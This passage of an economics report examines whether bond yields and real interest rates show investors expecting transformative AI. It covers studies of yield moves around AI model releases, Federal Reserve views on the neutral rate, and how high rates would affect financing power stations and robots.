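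r = ρ + γg

With a time preference of 1%, γ = 1 and growth of 30%, the real rate is 1% + 1 × 30% = 31%. At an ordinary growth rate of 2%, it is 3%. Doubling γ to 2 raises the rate at 30% growth from 31% to 61%.

The interest rate on a loan depends on growth over its term. If everyone knew that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in ten years, a five-year bond would still yield 3% today. A twenty-year bond would yield 17%, the average of ten years at 3% and ten years at 31%.

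Doubt greatly shrinks this effect. In the same example, investors who ruled out fast growth would pay $55 today for a promise of $100 in twenty years, and those certain of it would pay $3. Investors who gave it a 10% chance would pay almost $50, which corresponds to a yield of 3.5%. Even a 50% chance would raise the yield only to 6.2%. A low long-term rate is therefore good evidence that bond investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but weak evidence that they dismiss the possibility.

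### Growth, extinction and long-term bonds

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this reasoning to ask when investors expect transformative AI. They define good transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, the threshold Davidson used, and bad transformative AI as technology that causes human extinction.

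They argue that either prospect should raise real rates. Someone who expects humanity to die out before a loan falls due has no reason to lend, so the yearly probability of extinction, δ, adds directly to the rate:

r = ρ + γg + δ

A 10% chance of extinction before a twenty-year bond matures raises its yield by about half a percentage point. A 10% chance of fast growth has nearly the same effect in the example above, because in either outcome the final payment would be worth almost nothing to the buyer. High rates would therefore be a sign that investors expected a dramatic change, without showing whether they expected fast growth or extinction.

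Share prices are harder to interpret. Fast growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would also lower share prices.

In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come. Halperin was still discussing the puzzle in March 2026. The Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) lists among his topics why Silicon Valley's growth expectations aren't yet reflected in interest rates.

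The argument depends on growth and real rates moving together. In data from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues find that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the periods overlap and the sample is small. Chow and colleagues find similar results for 89 countries when they calculate real rates from surveys of expected inflation. But none of these countries has grown at close to 30% a year, so applying the formula to such growth means extrapolating far beyond the data.

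*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, last revised July 2026) describes a June 2026 version of the argument. That version keeps the main conclusion and reports that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth across countries. Earlier studies, many using short-term rates, had found a modest or even negative relationship. The 2026 version also allows for uncertainty, which can lower rates because people who are unsure of their future income save more.

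It also notes that rates might not rise if people are short-sighted, or if they quickly get used to a higher standard of living and want still more. New products could also keep rates from rising. If growth in 2040 brings treatments that people would pay a great deal for, an extra dollar then could be as valuable as one now, even to someone ten times richer. In the formula, this amounts to a much lower γ.

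### Bond yields around AI releases

If investors share this view of AI, long-term rates should rise when they learn that AI is progressing faster than they thought. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with US government bond yields in the weeks before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. The fall typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outside experts get early access to new models.

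Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates from the same years. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random dates would produce a result as extreme as the actual fall about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many different bonds. Over 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

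They then sorted the releases by how the median forecast date for general AI changed on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where it moved earlier. This pattern makes coincidence less likely, but it is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts.

Disappointing releases didn't raise yields either. Andrews and Farboodi suggest these releases may not have been very disappointing. On average, forecasters became slightly more confident around the time of these releases that human-level AI would exist by 2040, though they also pushed back their predicted date for a particular kind of general AI.

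With γ = 2, the formula translates the fall in yields after the average release into a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, or a drop of 0.098 points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Over 30 releases, the growth figure adds up to about 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI made investors expect growth to be that much slower. Andrews and Farboodi also find the model's assumptions implausible, so they consider other explanations.

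Investors becoming less worried about extinction can't alone explain the changes in bond prices. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in that risk shouldn't affect the price of one relative to the other. But ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones, which suggests investors also expected lower inflation.

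With only 30 releases, a few unusual weeks could affect the result. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, collapsed four days before OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day in March 2023. Andrews and Farboodi still found that yields fell when they left out any one, two or three dates, but leaving out certain pairs or groups of three made the result statistically insignificant.

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses much shorter windows of three days, which leave less time for unrelated news. It examines the neutral rate, or r\*, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates of r\* have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. This rise seems to support the growth theory, and some economists attribute part of it to AI.

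Christensen and Rudebusch find no sign that 26 AI releases from November 2022 to September 2025 raised the neutral interest rate. Their four estimates of the rate rose overall, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the periods around the releases. News about government deficits explains about a fifth of the overall increase, and news around Federal Reserve meetings explains none of it. They call the increase a puzzle and suggest that its cause may be global.

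The two papers aren't independent, because Christensen and Rudebusch took nearly all of their dates of AI events from Andrews and Farboodi. Investors may also learn about AI gradually, from company earnings or from using it at work. In that case, AI could be raising rates on days that aren't in either paper's list of events.

### Why good news might lower yields

The simplest explanation for low real interest rates is that investors don't believe in transformative AI, but this doesn't explain why rates fall after good news about AI. Investors who thought AI was irrelevant would have no reason to react. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a blog post about an early version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, answers its title question with "No", but Andrews and Farboodi themselves conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

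AI might also increase the demand for safe assets. In a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, which Andrews and Farboodi describe, AI makes wealthy households richer, and they save much of what they gain, which pushes interest rates down. Ordinary workers might also save more because they fear for their jobs, but there is little sign of that so far. The US personal saving rate is close to a historic low, according to Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

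The term premium, the extra yield investors want for tying up their money for many years, may also have fallen. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around AI releases to lower term premiums. PIMCO manages bond funds, so it has an interest in telling clients that AI is good for bonds, but the estimate comes from a Federal Reserve staff model. If the estimate is right, about half of the fall in yields does not reflect changes in how fast investors expect the economy to grow.

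AI could also make government bonds safer by raising tax revenue. In that case, the price of insurance against a US government default would probably fall after good AI news, but Andrews and Farboodi find no clear pattern of such falls.

Concentrated ownership is a different explanation, because the g in the formula should be the growth lenders expect in their own consumption. Suppose the economy grows by 11% a year but all the gains go to shareholders in AI companies. If buyers of safe bonds expect their own consumption to shrink by 1% a year, then with γ = 1 and a time preference of 1%, the safe rate is zero. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that models this. In his baseline, growth rises from 2% to 11%, and the safe rate falls to nearly zero.

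*Wealth Inequality, Labor Market Arrangements and the Secular Decline* supports the general idea with a model that does not involve AI. It attributes the long fall in real rates to rising inequality, with a shrinking group of people owning most of the shares.

But if good AI news shifts wealth toward shareholders, share prices should presumably rise when yields fall. Andrews and Farboodi find no lasting reaction in the S&P 500 or the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. This doesn't rule out such a shift, because shareholders might also demand a higher return for the greater risk, which would hold prices down.

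*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household's share of future AI labor depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. Households therefore compete to build wealth before then. In the paper's baseline, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16% before the technology exists, compared with about 3% without the competition. Owners of productive capital accept low returns because their wealth also gives them a claim on AI labor. Lenders presumably want compensation for giving up that claim, which would explain why interest rates rise while returns on productive capital fall.

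In his 2025 model, a robot company would find it expensive to borrow but could easily find owners willing to accept low profits. In his 2026 model, a safe borrower pays almost nothing, but the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand on shares, rises from 6% to more than 20%. Government bond yields near zero wouldn't mean that money for robot factories was cheap, because a robot company is not a safe borrower and might have to offer investors 20% a year or more.

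### What a boom displaces

The real rate also balances the supply of savings against the demand for investment. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r∗?*, finds that changes in both, but especially in the supply of capital, reduced the neutral rate in advanced economies by about 5 percentage points. A large buildout would increase the demand for investment. Suppose, using invented figures, that it requires $1 trillion a year, and that each extra point on the real rate leads people to save $50 billion more and other investors to cancel $150 billion of projects. The rate would then have to rise by five points, reducing consumer spending by $250 billion and other investment by $750 billion.

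Data centers are an early example. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that spending by the five largest data center investors could be about 20% of US private investment by 2027. Yet total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because the shares going to housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have fallen.

Data centers explain at most part of the decline in housing. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates to fight inflation, which would have made mortgages more expensive even without AI. But data centers compete with housing for building materials, and perhaps for funds. Because the growth in data center investment and the decline in housing roughly offset each other, the AI boom has so far put little pressure on real rates.

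A robot buildout could divert investment from housing in the same way, which would also free construction workers for factories and power stations. But Binder's 13% ceiling on seed investment already includes housing, so diverting that investment can help a buildout reach the ceiling but can't raise it. If data centers have already displaced much of homebuilding, a robot buildout would also have less to divert each year.

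AI has also made people spend more. McKay estimates that households spend about 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of stock wealth. At that rate, the rise in share prices since late 2022 adds consumption worth 0.5% to 1% of GDP a year, or roughly $150 billion to $300 billion. The resources consumed can't go into investment. If investors became excited about robots, higher share prices could raise consumption long before the first factories were finished.

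Easy credit has delayed the conflict between consumption and investment. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, says in *Progress and peril* (2026) that optimism about AI has helped keep financial conditions loose. But a Reuters columnist argued in May 2026 that the AI boom and rising borrowing costs were closely linked, and that spending on the scale of current AI plans was probably affecting bond markets more than that spring's oil shock.

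### The dispute at the Federal Reserve

Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI raises the neutral rate. Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, thinks it does. In a 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote, he said businesses will need a lot of capital to use AI, and that households may save less because they expect higher wages. He had already raised his estimate of the neutral rate slightly because of higher productivity.

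Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, and Stephen Miran, a former board member, emphasize AI's effect on supply. They argue that AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, which holds down inflation and lets the Fed keep interest rates lower for some time without overheating the economy. Christensen and Rudebusch take this argument to imply a lower neutral rate.

The two sides may be describing different stages of a buildout. A company has to buy a turbine before the turbine can produce anything, so investment adds to demand first and to supply later. McKay thinks AI has so far raised demand more than productive capacity, and he doubts that its productivity gains will soon make data centers easier to build. Even software prices have been flat or rising since generative AI appeared, though higher hardware costs explain part of that. Barr's reasoning seems more plausible for the first years of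 a buildout, while the Warsh view could fit a later period when robots do much of the construction.

The fall in yields around AI releases is some evidence for Warsh and Miran's view. But a central bank can't create savings by holding rates down, and cheaper loans would mostly push up the price of scarce equipment.

The effect on real rates also depends on how long productivity gains continue. Liberty Street Economics distinguishes a one-time rise in what the economy can produce from a lasting increase in its growth rate. If AI raised consumption by 10% over five years and then had no further effect, the formula with γ = 1 would add 2 points to the real rate for those five years and nothing afterward. Rates would stay high for the life of a power station only if the faster growth lasted that long.

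### How much people would save

High rates wouldn't necessarily stop a buildout, because they also reward saving. Rearranging the formula gives the growth that savers would choose at a given rate:

g = (r − ρ)/γ

In Binder's one-equation model, a fully automated economy can add about 60% to its capital each year, so it could pay savers a real return of about 60%. With a time preference of 1% and γ = 2, savers would choose growth of 29.5% a year. They would reinvest about half of net output, the same share as in Binder's 50% case, and the economy would double in 2.3 years. With γ = 1, they would reinvest 98% and the economy would double in 1.2 years.

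The savings rate that Binder leaves open therefore depends largely on γ, at least if owners share the gains and plan ahead as the formula assumes. McKay doubts that they do, because he thinks few people expect a richer economy to make them richer themselves. Such people wouldn't cut their saving in advance, so rates would rise less before the buildout than the formula predicts, and early investors could raise money more cheaply.

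### The price of waiting

An investor who pays for a project at the start and waits two years for its first output gives up two years of interest. At 5% a year, this adds about 10% to the cost, because 1.05² is 1.1025. At 30%, it adds 69%. The table shows the effect of other delays.

| Wait before first output | Added cost at 2% | At 5% | At 15% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% | 2% | 7% | 14% |
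| 1 year | 2% | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 years | 4% | 10% | 32% | 69% |
| 5 years | 10% | 28% | 101% | 271% |

Builders usually spend the money gradually, which reduces the added cost. If they spread it evenly over the two years, the added cost is about 5% at an interest rate of 5% and 31% at a rate of 30%.

High interest rates barely affect the case for buying a robot that pays for itself in six weeks. Even at 30% a year, six weeks of interest on its full price is only about 3% of that price. For a later robot that needs a new workstation, the same rate raises the payback time from about 1.7 years to 2.3, which is noticeable but probably not enough to stop the purchase.

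High interest rates greatly raise the income a power station needs, because it takes years to build and then earns its money slowly. Suppose a station costs $1 billion at the start, takes two years to build and runs for 25 years. At an interest rate of 5%, it must earn about $78 million a year after running costs to repay its investors with interest. At 30%, it must earn about $508 million a year, or 6.5 times as much.

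At high rates, investors also care less about how long an asset lasts. The years after the fifth account for about 69% of the value of a steady 25-year income at a rate of 5%, but only 27% at 30%. At 30%, an investor would give up much of a station's working life to get it running a year sooner.

Higher real interest rates could change which power stations companies build. In an example with invented figures, a gas plant costs $1,000 per kilowatt and takes one year to build, while a nuclear plant costs $6,000 and takes six years, with all the money spent at the start. Including interest, the finished nuclear plant costs nearly 8 times as much as the gas plant at a 5% rate and about 22 times as much at 30%. Nuclear's cheaper fuel could offset the difference at the lower rate but probably not at the higher one. Solar panels are quick to install but also require most of the money in advance,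 so they would lose some of their advantage over gas.

### Power stations and the starting date

Electricity is already the slowest major industry to double in Binder's sector model, which contains no interest rates. High rates would slow it further if they led investors to put off power stations and buy robots and servers first. The buildout might still start on the same date if its start is defined as the first large investment, but if it is defined as the doubling of electricity output, each year that developers put off the stations would delay it by up to a year.

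Robot owners, however, could afford much more expensive electricity. A robot that draws 0.3 kilowatts around the clock uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $263 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and about $1,700 at 65 cents. Its owner would still pay the higher price even if competition had reduced the robot's earnings to $30,000 a year. Computing would add to the bill, but higher prices would mainly hurt households and energy-intensive industries such as metal smelting. Harm to smelters could also slow the buildout, which needs their metal.

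High electricity prices would therefore get many power stations built despite high interest rates, as long as investors expected those prices to last. That is a demanding condition for an asset that lasts 25 years. If a station has to recover most of its cost in the first five years, a robot boom that fails in the third year would ruin the station's owners.

A company that finances a station before rates rise has a large advantage. With a fixed 5% loan for 25 years, the owner in the example keeps paying $78 million a year, while a competitor who starts at 30% needs $508 million. The lender bears the loss, because if rates rose to 30% just as the station opened, the remaining payments would be worth about $260 million, less than a quarter of what the borrower owed.

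A lender who expected this would refuse to lend at 5%. Long-term loans for a buildout are therefore cheap mainly while lenders doubt that it will happen. An AI company or government more confident than bond investors could borrow during that period to finance power stations, transmission lines and mines.

### How far foreign savings help

A country can invest more than it saves by borrowing from the rest of the world. The world outside the US produces about $75 trillion a year. If it saves 27% of that, the share *GATE* uses for the whole world, its savings are about $20 trillion. Five percent of those savings would give American investors an extra $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. If all of it went into the autonomous sector and raised seed investment from 1% to 4% of GDP, the first doubling in Binder's equation would come after 6.4 years instead of 8.7.

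Other countries already use most of these savings to replace worn-out buildings and machines. To send an extra $1 trillion abroad, they would have to consume less, build less at home or let some of their capital run down. They would be more willing if they saw few opportunities at home. Cristina Arellano, another economist at the Minneapolis Fed, found people in Europe more pessimistic than Americans on a recent visit, according to Horwich. European savers might therefore be willing to invest in American robots.

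How much foreign investment speeds up the buildout also depends on what the US imports with it. When foreigners invest an extra $1 trillion in the US, the country can import $1 trillion more than it otherwise would. Imported machine tools and transformers speed up the buildout directly, while imported clothes and furniture help only to the extent that American workers and factories can switch to making equipment, which takes time.

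Political barriers could limit the flow. Christensen and Rudebusch describe growing restrictions and tensions in international trade and finance. They also note that neutral rates appear to have risen in many countries during the 2020s, which suggests savings are becoming harder to get elsewhere too.

Foreign savings would help most if one country started its buildout well before the others. If the US, China and Europe all began at about the same time, they would compete for the same savings and the same turbines, and real rates would rise in all of them.
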